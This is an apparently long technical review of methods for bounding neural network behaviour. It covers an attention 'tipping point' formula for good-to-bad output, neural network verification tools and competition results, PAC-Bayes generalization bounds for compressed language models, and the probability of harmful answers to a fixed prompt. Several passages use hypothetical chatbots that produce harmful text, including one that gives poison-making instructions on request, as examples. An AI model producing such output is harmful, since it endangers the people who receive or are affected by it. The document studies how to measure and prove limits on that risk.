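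In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced funding for Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test ECD at a meaningful scale. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they will also examine whether being able to predict training gives practical control over it, such as steering it towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The formula alone cannot do this, because it depends only on the training loss. Two valleys with the same depth and shape are equally likely outcomes, even if the model in one of them behaves badly on inputs outside the training data. Training would favour the better model only if researchers changed the loss or if aligned solutions turned out to lie in wider valleys.

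### A formula for when output turns bad

While ECD concerns the result of training, Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, tried to predict the moment when a finished model's answer turns from good to bad. The two physicists at George Washington University modelled a single attention head, without the learned matrices that normally produce its queries and keys. The model represents each token, or each group of phrases with similar meaning, by a vector, and chooses the next token in three steps:

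1. Take the dot product of the last token's vector with the vector of every token so far. The exponentials of these numbers, scaled to add up to 1, are the attention weights.
2. Average all the vectors using these weights.
3. Choose the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the average.

Suppose the prompt is A, good output is B and bad output is D, and the model starts with B. After n good tokens, the average is proportional to e^(A·B) A + n e^(B·B) B. The model switches to D once this average has a larger dot product with D than with B. The number of good tokens before the switch is therefore

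n* = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)],

rounded up. In an example from Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, A is (0.383, −0.321, 0), B is (0.820, 0, 0) and D is (0.866, 0.500, 0). The formula gives 2.65, so the model produces three good tokens and then turns bad.

Each good token pulls the average towards B. This eventually favours D if B·D is larger than B·B, which can happen only if D is longer than B. If all the vectors were the same length, a good answer would never tip in this model. The result can also be very sensitive to the vectors. Lowering D's first coordinate by about 3%, from 0.866 to 0.843, raises n* from three to six, and at 0.820 or below the output never tips.

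Johnson and Huo call the formula exact, and it is exact for this one head. They first tested it by simulating the same head numerically, and the head switched after ten good tokens, as predicted. This result confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real language models, which have many heads and layers, with other components between them.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested an approximate version of the formula on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They represented good and bad output each by the average internal vector of six phrases, and used three prompts per model, for 18 cases. The formula was right in 16. Always predicting that the output would be bad from the start would have been right in 13.

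The reported p-value of 0.0007 for 16 out of 18 comes from a comparison with coin tosses. A method that is right 72% of the time, like the constant prediction, would get at least 16 out of 18 right about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the formula improves on the constant prediction is weak. Both errors involved negation. The internal vector for a sentence like "The Earth is not flat" was close to the vectors for the false claim, although the sentence is true.

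One of the two measures of when the output turned bad was not independent of the prediction, because it also used dot products with the same good and bad vectors. For the other, independent measure, a commercial language model classified whole sentences and people checked its labels.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to any number of layers. They acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version, but the new derivation still leaves out two main parts of a transformer: the normalisation of vectors between layers and the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. For this reduced model, a general equation gives the exact combined effect of all the layers, but it uses attention weights that can only be obtained by running the model. The equation for the tipping point needs further simplifications,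 including one head per layer and no learned matrices.

In their test on seven models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, a rule based on this theory correctly sorted 19 of 21 cases into immediate and delayed tipping. This is much easier than predicting the number of good tokens before the switch. The rule also uses the first token the model generates, so it is not a prediction from the prompt alone.

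The models in these tests, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, are far less capable than current chatbots and were not trained to refuse harmful requests. Johnson and Huo expect such training to delay or suppress tipping for some subjects by moving the good and bad vectors apart, though a new kind of prompt might bring it back. They could not apply the formula to ChatGPT-4o because its internal vectors are not public, so they compared the theory with a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which sent the chatbot 60 risky prompts 20 times each and judged 53% of the responses harmful. They found the general pattern compatible with their formula, including differences between subjects and answers that became steadily more harmful, but they did not test any predicted value of n* in this comparison.

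## Output bounds computed from a network's weights

Researchers in network verification calculate bounds on the outputs of a real network, whereas physicists' theories of very wide networks and single attention heads replace it with a simpler one. A trained network is a fixed formula whose weights its developer can read, so the developer can choose a set of inputs and calculate a range that contains the output for every input in the set. The calculation needs no test data or probabilities, and it covers inputs unlike any in training, as long as they are in the set.

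Such a range bounds the network's output, not its error. If an emulator provably predicts a drag between 90 and 110 for every wing in some family, the true drag of one of those wings could still be 150. For image classifiers, researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label, right or wrong, to every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most a small amount.

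### Interval propagation

The simplest method sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes relu(3a − 2b + 1), where a lies between 0 and 1, b lies between 0 and 2, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The weighted sum is lowest when a is 0 and b is 2, which gives −3, and highest when a is 1 and b is 0, which gives 4. After relu, the range is 0 to 4. Doing this for every unit in the first layer gives the input ranges for the second layer, and so on to the output. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

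The output range computed by interval arithmetic always contains the true range, but it may be far wider. For example, y = relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1, each relu term also ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for y. The method doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x, so it allows one to be 1 while the other is 0. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the excess width usually grows from one layer to the next.

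### Lines and splits

Linear relaxation bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves information about how each value depends on them. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is x, so the difference is x − x, or exactly 0.

The method is no longer exact when a unit's input can be either positive or negative. If x ranges from −1 to 1, relu(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. These lines differ by 1/2, so y is at most 1/2 and, by symmetry, at least −1/2. Interval arithmetic again gives −1 to 1. Any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is also valid, but a slope of 0 or 1 gives a limit of 1 instead of 1/2. The best tools therefore adjust the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

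Splitting the input range at 0 removes the remaining slack. For x between −1 and 0 both terms are 0, and for x between 0 and 1 both are x, so y is 0 in each half. Verification tools use splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. If the first bound they compute is too loose to settle the question, they split the input set, or split one unit into cases where its input is positive or negative. They then bound each part separately and keep splitting the parts that remain unsettled.

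The number of parts can grow exponentially. Cutting five input ranges into ten pieces each gives 100,000 boxes. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Splitting on units produces up to 2³⁰⁰ cases for a network with 300 units.

No known method avoids this in general. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Each problem encodes a logical formula as a network with one hidden layer, which can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A tool that always gave exact answers quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, but every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier, and four tools in the competition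 solved all 100 problems, which had up to 100 variables.

### When the inputs are random

A range of outputs doesn't show which outputs are likely. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, TU Wien, 2025) presents a method for networks with random inputs that bounds the probability that the output is at most y, for every value y. If failure means an output above some threshold, the method also gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure.

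A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with straight edges, called polytopes, and its output is a linear function of the inputs within each one. The method uses this structure to compute the probability that the output is at most some value y. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network computes relu(2x − 1). The output is 0 for x below 0.5 and 2x − 1 above it. For y = 0.6, the probability is exactly 80%, because the output is at most 0.6 when x is at most 0.8. With more inputs, the method finds the part of each polytope where the output is at most y, cuts that part into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and integrates the probability density over each.

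Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU. For these, Kofnov and colleagues build two ReLU networks, one whose output is never below the original network's and one whose output is never above it. They do this by replacing each smooth curve with straight segments above and below it. The higher network's output is no more likely than the original's to be at or below y, so it gives the lower bound on that probability, and the lower network gives the upper bound. They also bound the input density from above and below when it isn't already a piecewise polynomial. With more segments and smaller pieces, both bounds converge to the true probability.

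Their test networks were small. One had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and predicted the progression of diabetes, with random noise on one input. Over 73 test cases, the upper and lower bounds differed by 1.3 percentage points on average. For networks that classified irises and wines, with one to three random inputs, the average gap ranged from 0.008 to 7.6 points. Kofnov and colleagues also estimated the same probabilities by simulation with 100 million random samples. In the diabetes cases, the simulated values fell outside the proven bounds at about 7 of the 20 points they checked. The simulation errors at those points could have been small, because the bounds are extremely narrow wherever the probability barely changes with y.

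The number of polytopes limits which networks the method can handle. It can grow like the width of the widest layer raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. For the diabetes network, this is about 33,000 polytopes with one random input, 35 trillion with three and 10⁴⁵ with ten. Kofnov and colleagues say the method applies in principle to a wide class of networks, including convolutional ones, but leave faster algorithms for larger networks to future work. The user must also supply the input distribution, which must be confined to a box. Unlike McDiarmid's inequality, the method allows the inputs to depend on one another, but its bounds may be false if the real inputs follow a different distribution.

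### Proofs that use a mechanism

Interval and relaxation methods compute bounds from a network's weights without using any knowledge of the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network in this way makes proofs of its performance shorter.

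In one experiment, 151 transformers were trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, and started from different random weights. The goal was to bound each transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs, each equally likely. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs, so a computer can try them all. Averaged across the transformers, the accuracy was 99.92%.

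In the learned algorithm, the attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, so its attention goes almost entirely to the largest number. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

Gross and colleagues turned parts of this explanation into proofs. One proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the model is right on lists that contain only 50, 30 and 12, and on lists that contain only 50, 30 and 7, it must also be right on the list 12, 7, 50, 30. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being attended to. They replace a large table of attention scores with a simple approximation and assume that the approximation's error does as much damage as possible.

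| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Best shorter proof | 70.2% | 2 million |

All three figures are valid lower bounds for the same models. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The saving hardly matters for lists of four numbers, since a modern graphics processor does 140 trillion operations in seconds. It would matter for lists of 20 numbers, because trying all 64²⁰ lists is impossible, while the cubic proof would need only 25 times as much computation as it does for four numbers, according to its formula.

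Among the 102 proof strategies tested, shorter proofs tended to explain more of the model's behaviour. For proofs of a given type, the bound was also tighter when the simple approximation was closer to the model's real attention scores. A bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because both accuracy and simplicity count towards the grade.

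The main obstacle was noise from approximating three of the matrices that produce the attention scores. Each approximation has a small error. In practice these errors mostly do not accumulate, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why, so their proof had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude too large and made the accuracy bound trivial. As with relu(x) − relu(x), the limit is loose because the method does not track how two quantities are related. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small, and suggest settling for arguments about typical cases, which would give estimates instead of bounds.

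Researchers have since applied related ideas to larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the most likely next token of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. The calculation can miss part of the effect, so its certificates are well-tested estimates rather than proofs, and the paper multiplies its error limits by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 let some false certificates through. A factor of 2 gave none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but lowered the share of cases certified at one size of change from 54% to 40%. The 450 checks used only 150 different inputs, so even if these were independent, the rule of three would allow false certificates for up to 2% of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead extracts the part of a transformer that performs one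 task and uses a solver to check claims about it over a finite list of inputs.

### What the tools could verify in 2025 and 2026

A yearly competition compares verification tools using standard problems, hardware and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. In 2026 the results covered 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

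| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
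| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The small networks near the top of the table come closest to what an engineer wants. For the controllers, a proof covers every state the system can be in within fixed limits. When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance problems, each took between seconds and days to solve, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Surrogates for physical simulations often have similarly few inputs, so the same tools could bound their McDiarmid diameters.

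The results for images are much more local. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were harder to verify. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The tools had to show that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the label. This set excludes cases that a basic method could prove and cases where an attack succeeded, so 123 out of 200 is a success rate on hard cases.

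Attention makes transformers difficult to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities. Suppose two tokens each have the value 10 and an attention weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is exactly 10, but interval arithmetic ignores this constraint and gives 8 to 12. A common remedy is the zonotope, which represents a set of values that can share the same unknowns, so errors can cancel. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, explain that ordinary zonotopes cannot precisely describe softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1, and that existing tools for a more expressive version take exponential time. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, found tighter linear bounds for transformers, and the improvement was larger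 in deeper networks.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools must fit the weights and the relaxation's matrices on a single processor. They adapt methods from large-scale training to spread the memory load over several processors.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were classified correctly under every allowed change. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

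A proof from such a tool also depends on the tool being correct. On the regular problems, the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer against the winner and 94 against NeuralSAT, which came fourth. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. The organisers penalise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample, and almost none of these problems has one that is easy to find, so ACT's result needs independent confirmation. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network uses finite precision. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

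### Harmful text as a property

However much computing power is available, a proof requires a precise statement of the inputs it covers and the property to be proved. For a controller, the inputs are ranges of speeds and positions, and the property is an inequality. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a claim like "the chatbot never produces harmful text".

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how hard it is to define the input set. They are small filters meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each problem starts with a sentence and generated variants that have the same meaning. A language model converts each variant into 30 numbers, and the input set is the smallest box around the resulting points. The task is to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. Two tools settled all 1,080 boxes, so computing the bound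 was no longer an obstacle. But a box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out a rephrasing that nobody generated. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that converts the sentences.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, stay closer to real text by considering attacks that replace words with synonyms. The set of possible inputs is then well defined but large. If each of 20 words has five options, the sentence has about 95 trillion versions. A proof for all of them would still not cover the same question phrased in a different way.

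For GPT-2, by contrast, the property in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* is exact, since a computer can check whether the most likely next token has changed. The hard part is computing a strict bound, and it gets harder as the answer gets longer. Each token the model outputs becomes part of the next input, so once a bound allows two different tokens, the calculation has to cover both.

A developer could try to define harm using the score of a classifier attached to the chatbot's output, then prove that the score never exceeds some limit. The proof would bound only the score, so it would still hold if the chatbot produced harmful text that the classifier scored too low. Whether a text leads to harm also depends on what people do with it, so a bound on harm would require a model of the world outside the network.

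The input set is also hard to define here. If it included all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, the claim would be false for almost any useful chatbot, because a user can paste in a harmful text and ask for a translation. The developer would have to exclude such prompts, which first requires a definition of harmful text.

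## Generalization bounds for large language models

Statistical learning theory bounds a model's average loss on new examples from the training distribution, where the loss is a number that scores the model on each example. This requires only a choice of loss, whereas a proof about a network's outputs requires an exact description of the inputs and of the property to be proved. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of its training photographs and 5% of new ones. Its generalization gap is the difference, 3 percentage points. The developer can measure the training error exactly, so adding it to an upper bound on the gap gives an upper bound on the error for new photographs.

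Suppose a model is chosen before anyone sees the data, and its losses lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average loss on n independent examples falls more than t below its true average loss is at most exp(−2nt²). But training picks a model because it fits the data, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. The simplest remedy is to bound the gap for all N candidates at once. The probability that any of them has a gap larger than t is at most N exp(−2nt²), so with confidence 1 − δ the chosen model's gap is at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

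A model with 4 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings. If it learns from 456,285 questions, the formula limits the gap to about 220. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Classical measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, also grow with the number of parameters, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that these measures give vacuous bounds for modern language models.

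### Charging for the model that training finds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge less for some candidates than for others. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over candidate models. After training, she chooses another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples,

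true loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

Both losses are averages over models drawn from Q and lie between 0 and 1. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that are improbable under the prior P. The other term accounts for the risk that the training sample is unrepresentative and is usually small. With 10 million examples and δ = 5%, it is 11.7.

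The bound holds for every Q at once, so the developer may use any training method and choose Q after seeing the results, but she must choose the prior beforehand. If she could choose the prior afterwards, she would put all its weight on the trained model. The KL term would then be zero, and the bound would imply almost no gap even for a model that had merely memorised its training data.

Compression provides a useful prior. Suppose the developer fixes a file format in advance, in which no valid file is the beginning of another, and gives each model a prior probability of 2^(−C), where C is the length of its file in bits. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior. If Q puts all its weight on one model, the KL term is ln(1/P) for that model, which is at most C ln 2. At most 2^C models have files of C bits, so a model with a short file is unlikely to fit the data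 by luck.

For example, if a model compresses to 8 million bits and has 10 million training examples, the square-root term is about 0.53, so a training error of 2% could become as much as 55% on new data. With a billion examples, the term is about 0.05. The term depends almost entirely on the ratio of bits to examples, and keeping it to 0.05 allows about one bit for every 139 examples.

### Free energy

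Which Q gives the best bound? The answer is clearest in a version of the bound that is linear in the KL term. For any λ fixed in advance,

true loss ≤ training loss + KL(Q‖P)/λ + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8n).

Only the first two terms on the right depend on Q. Their sum is smallest when the probability of each model h is

Q(h) = P(h) exp(−λ × training loss of h) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. It describes a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, with the training loss as the energy and 1/λ as the temperature. The negative of the KL term acts as the entropy. The sum being minimised is therefore energy minus temperature times entropy, which is the free energy, and its lowest value is −(ln Z)/λ. Catoni gave his 2007 monograph on these bounds the subtitle "the thermodynamics of statistical learning".

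Suppose one model has a training loss of 0.10, a thousand others each have a loss of 0.12, and the prior gives them all equal probability. At λ = 100, the thousand together get 135 times as much probability as the best model, because their number outweighs their slightly higher loss. At λ = 1,000, a lower temperature, the best model gets all but two millionths of the probability.

The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the Gibbs distribution with λ = n when the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the data. This posterior became far too narrow for the interatomic potentials.

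Work on language models mostly doesn't use the Gibbs distribution, and instead assigns all the probability to one compressed model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) explain that companies deploy a single fixed model, and that repeatedly sampling models from a distribution would be slow.

### Compressing a model through its training

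In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for small networks with random weights and many more parameters than training examples. In 2024 Lotfi and co-authors obtained such bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 by training them in compressible forms and quantizing them, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. In 2025 Finzi and co-authors, using 4 bits per weight, extended the bounds to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

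A file of quantized weights grows in step with the model, however little the model has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, instead describe a model by how to train it. They use two models, a teacher that learns from real text and a student that will be compressed. At each training step:

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
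2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes accepted batches look like samples from the teacher.
3. The file records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the seed, the untrained student and the file can repeat the training exactly, without the teacher. Recording each number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. If the two distributions agree, a few bits are enough. If the teacher typically assigns its own batches a thousand times the probability that the student does, each number takes about 10 bits plus a small overhead.

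A bound that uses this description length also requires the loss to have an upper limit. Language models are usually scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the next token, which is infinite if that probability is zero. Researchers therefore smooth the predictions by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and a 1% mixture, the loss is at most about 15.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The basic bound would multiply the gap by this range, so a gap of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale would become about 0.8 nats.

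Finzi and co-authors derived a tighter formula. If c is the description length times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens (plus a small term for confidence), the gap is at most

c ln V + (Σ + √2) √c,

where V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies. At 20 tokens per parameter, a file with 4 bits per parameter gives 2.0 + 0.37Σ nats. Qiu and colleagues got close to 1 bit per parameter, which gives 0.64 + 0.19Σ. Even without the Σ part, a gap of 0.64 nats means that the typical probability given to the correct token could be 1.9 times lower on new text than in training. For 2.0 nats, the factor is 7.6.

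The new bound was lower than one for an idealised 4-bit model that loses no accuracy in quantization. It also improved as models grew, because the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the proven gap will shrink towards zero. Larger models also needed fewer total bits to reach a given loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. Later passes lowered the training loss, but the longer description of the model raised the bound by more.

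Nobody writes these files in practice because encoding them would take too much computation. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters trained on 4,000 batches needs about 25,000 bits per batch, and the encoder would have to search roughly 2^25,000 candidates for each batch. Qiu and colleagues instead compute the file's length by sampling batches directly from the teacher, which takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The bound requires only that a short file exists, and they prove that its length would probably be close to the computed value.

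### Small updates to large models

Developers who adapt an existing model have to describe only the update. The existing model was fixed before they saw the new data, so they can treat it as part of the file format. Zhu and colleagues applied this approach to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks that a program can check and training reinforces the successful attempts.

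A model can give different answers to the same question because it samples each token. Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers in advance from a fixed Gumbel distribution. They add one to each possible token's score and choose the token with the highest total, which selects each token with the probability the model assigns it. The answer is then a deterministic function of the question, the random numbers and the model, so the usual argument for generalization bounds applies.

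They first trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This teacher was too large to certify, so they trained a student to imitate it through a far smaller update, TinyLoRA, and rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five levels. The bound's penalty for complexity depends only on the student, however much computation went into finding it. The students' updates compressed to about 1/15,000 the size of the teachers' on average, and the students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.

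The experiments covered mathematics (456,285 problems), programming (504,885), general knowledge (438,908) and database queries (2.5 million). The lower bound on the student's accuracy, which holds with 95% confidence, was 6–11% below its measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the original model. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

These bounds require that the original model was fixed independently of the training questions. Some of the general-knowledge questions came from public collections years older than Qwen3.5, such as ARC (2018) and MMLU (2021). If the model had already learned the answers, its accuracy on them could overstate its accuracy on new questions, and the bound might be false.

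Lamb and colleagues certified language models that judge a chatbot's answers. They adapted each of five existing judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, to four collections of labelled examples. Their smallest update for one 8-billion-parameter judge has 32 trained numbers, one for each layer. These take 64 bits at 2 bits each. Storing a separate scale for every layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576, but using one scale for all the layers reduces the total to 80.

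The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard 8B. The limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Examples | Number | Error on test data, tiny update | Proven limit | Error on test data, ordinary LoRA | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 9.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 10.7% | 100% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 11.2% | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 100% |

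The limit for BeaverTails is very tight. But in every row, the judge with the useful limit makes more mistakes than the one with the vacuous limit, so a developer who chose the judge with the better proven limit would deploy the less accurate one.

An ordinary test on fresh data can give a tighter limit. If the developer held back 200 of the 792 Egida examples, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true error at most 8.7 points above the error on those 200, with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the update. For the ordinary LoRA judge, the limit would be about 18%, half the one in the table, provided that training on the other 592 examples did not make the judge much worse. Lamb and colleagues reply that held-out examples are hard to spare when labels are scarce, and that such a test doesn't explain which properties of a model help it generalise. The second point seems stronger, because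 the limit in their experiments depended much more on the size of the update than on the size of the judge.

### Which model the certificate covers

Two different files can describe models that behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all such versions and use the negative log of the total as the complexity term in their bound. Suppose three settings of the weights are equally probable and two of them always have the same loss. The term is ln 3 for one setting but ln 1.5 for the behaviour those two share, a reduction of one bit. For a small four-layer language model, they could prove a reduction of 3,206 bits, and the upper limit on its next-token loss fell from 0.633 to 0.602 bits.

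They also measured the effect of certain changes on larger models. In SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, they found 21,874 output-layer weights whose signs could be flipped in any combination with little effect. On new text from the same source, the probability that any of these combinations changes a prediction is at most 0.12% or 0.29%, depending on how precisely the model stores its working memory. These bounds limit how often the edited model differs from the unedited one, which may itself be wrong.

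Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that compression results usually apply to an altered model, and that nobody has bounded how that model relates to the original. The objection is fair, because Qiu and colleagues certify the student rather than the teacher, and Lamb and colleagues' certificates are useful only to a company that deploys the compressed judge.

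Than and Phan offer an alternative that leaves the network unchanged. They divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a bound from the training loss and the number of examples in each region. For one large image classifier with a measured error of 20%, they report a bound of 30%. They state the theorem for any model, regardless of how it was fitted, but it cannot hold without some further condition. A lookup table that gives the correct label for every training photograph and a wrong label for all others would receive the same bound as a good network with no training errors, yet it would fail on practically every new photograph.

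### Tokens, documents and rare failures

The basic bound assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend heavily on one another. For example, a model that compresses to 8 million bits might be trained on a billion tokens, split into a million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the tokens were independent, the gap would be at most 0.05. If only the documents are independent, n is one million and the formula gives 1.7, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

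A technique like the one used to prove McDiarmid's inequality avoids some of this loss. It goes through the text one token at a time and compares the loss on each token with the loss expected given the preceding text. These differences average out to zero even when the tokens are dependent, so every token can count toward the sample size. However, the guarantee is for newly drawn next tokens after the passages in the training text. Extending it to new documents requires another assumption about how documents vary. Eamaz and Soltanalian made their examples independent by drawing 530,000 passages at random, with replacement, from a fixed collection, and their loss bound for the small model covers only that collection.

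A bound on average loss permits rare, severe failures, even if it holds for new documents. Suppose a chatbot gives working instructions for making a poison whenever someone asks, and one prompt in 100,000 is such a request. With a million prompts a day, it would give out the instructions about ten times daily. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and any other answer a loss of 0, the chatbot's average loss is 0.00001. A certificate that the average loss is at most 0.05 would be correct, and it would remain correct if harmful answers were 5,000 times as common.

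Next-token loss is an even less direct measure of harm, because it measures how well a model predicts text. If the training text contains harmful instructions, a model that can reproduce them has a lower loss than one that cannot.

A developer could count harmful answers as the loss and try to prove a much smaller bound. When a model has no failures on its training examples, a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound limits the failure rate to about (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n, without the square root. Even for an 80-bit update, proving a failure rate below one in a million on prompts from the same distribution would take about 68 million examples without a failure, compared with 3 million fresh tests under the rule of three. Both methods need a correct label for every answer, and the best judge in Lamb and colleagues' experiments has a proven upper bound of 16.9% on its error rate.

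## The probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt

A bound on average loss covers a whole distribution of prompts. A developer can also fix one prompt and ask how often the model answers it harmfully. Because chatbots usually sample each token, the same prompt may produce a refusal for one person and harmful instructions for another.

When the prompt is fixed, the developer can draw independent test answers by the same random procedure that produces users' answers. This removes some of the earlier difficulties, but the result covers only that prompt.

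### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers form a tree that starts at the prompt. Each branch adds one token, and each path from the start to an end is a complete answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path, and the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that the judge labels harmful.

Suppose a model begins 99% of its answers with "Sorry" and 1% with "Sure". Of the answers that begin with "Sure", 2% are harmful, compared with 0.01% of those that begin with "Sorry". The probability of a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 3 in 10,000.

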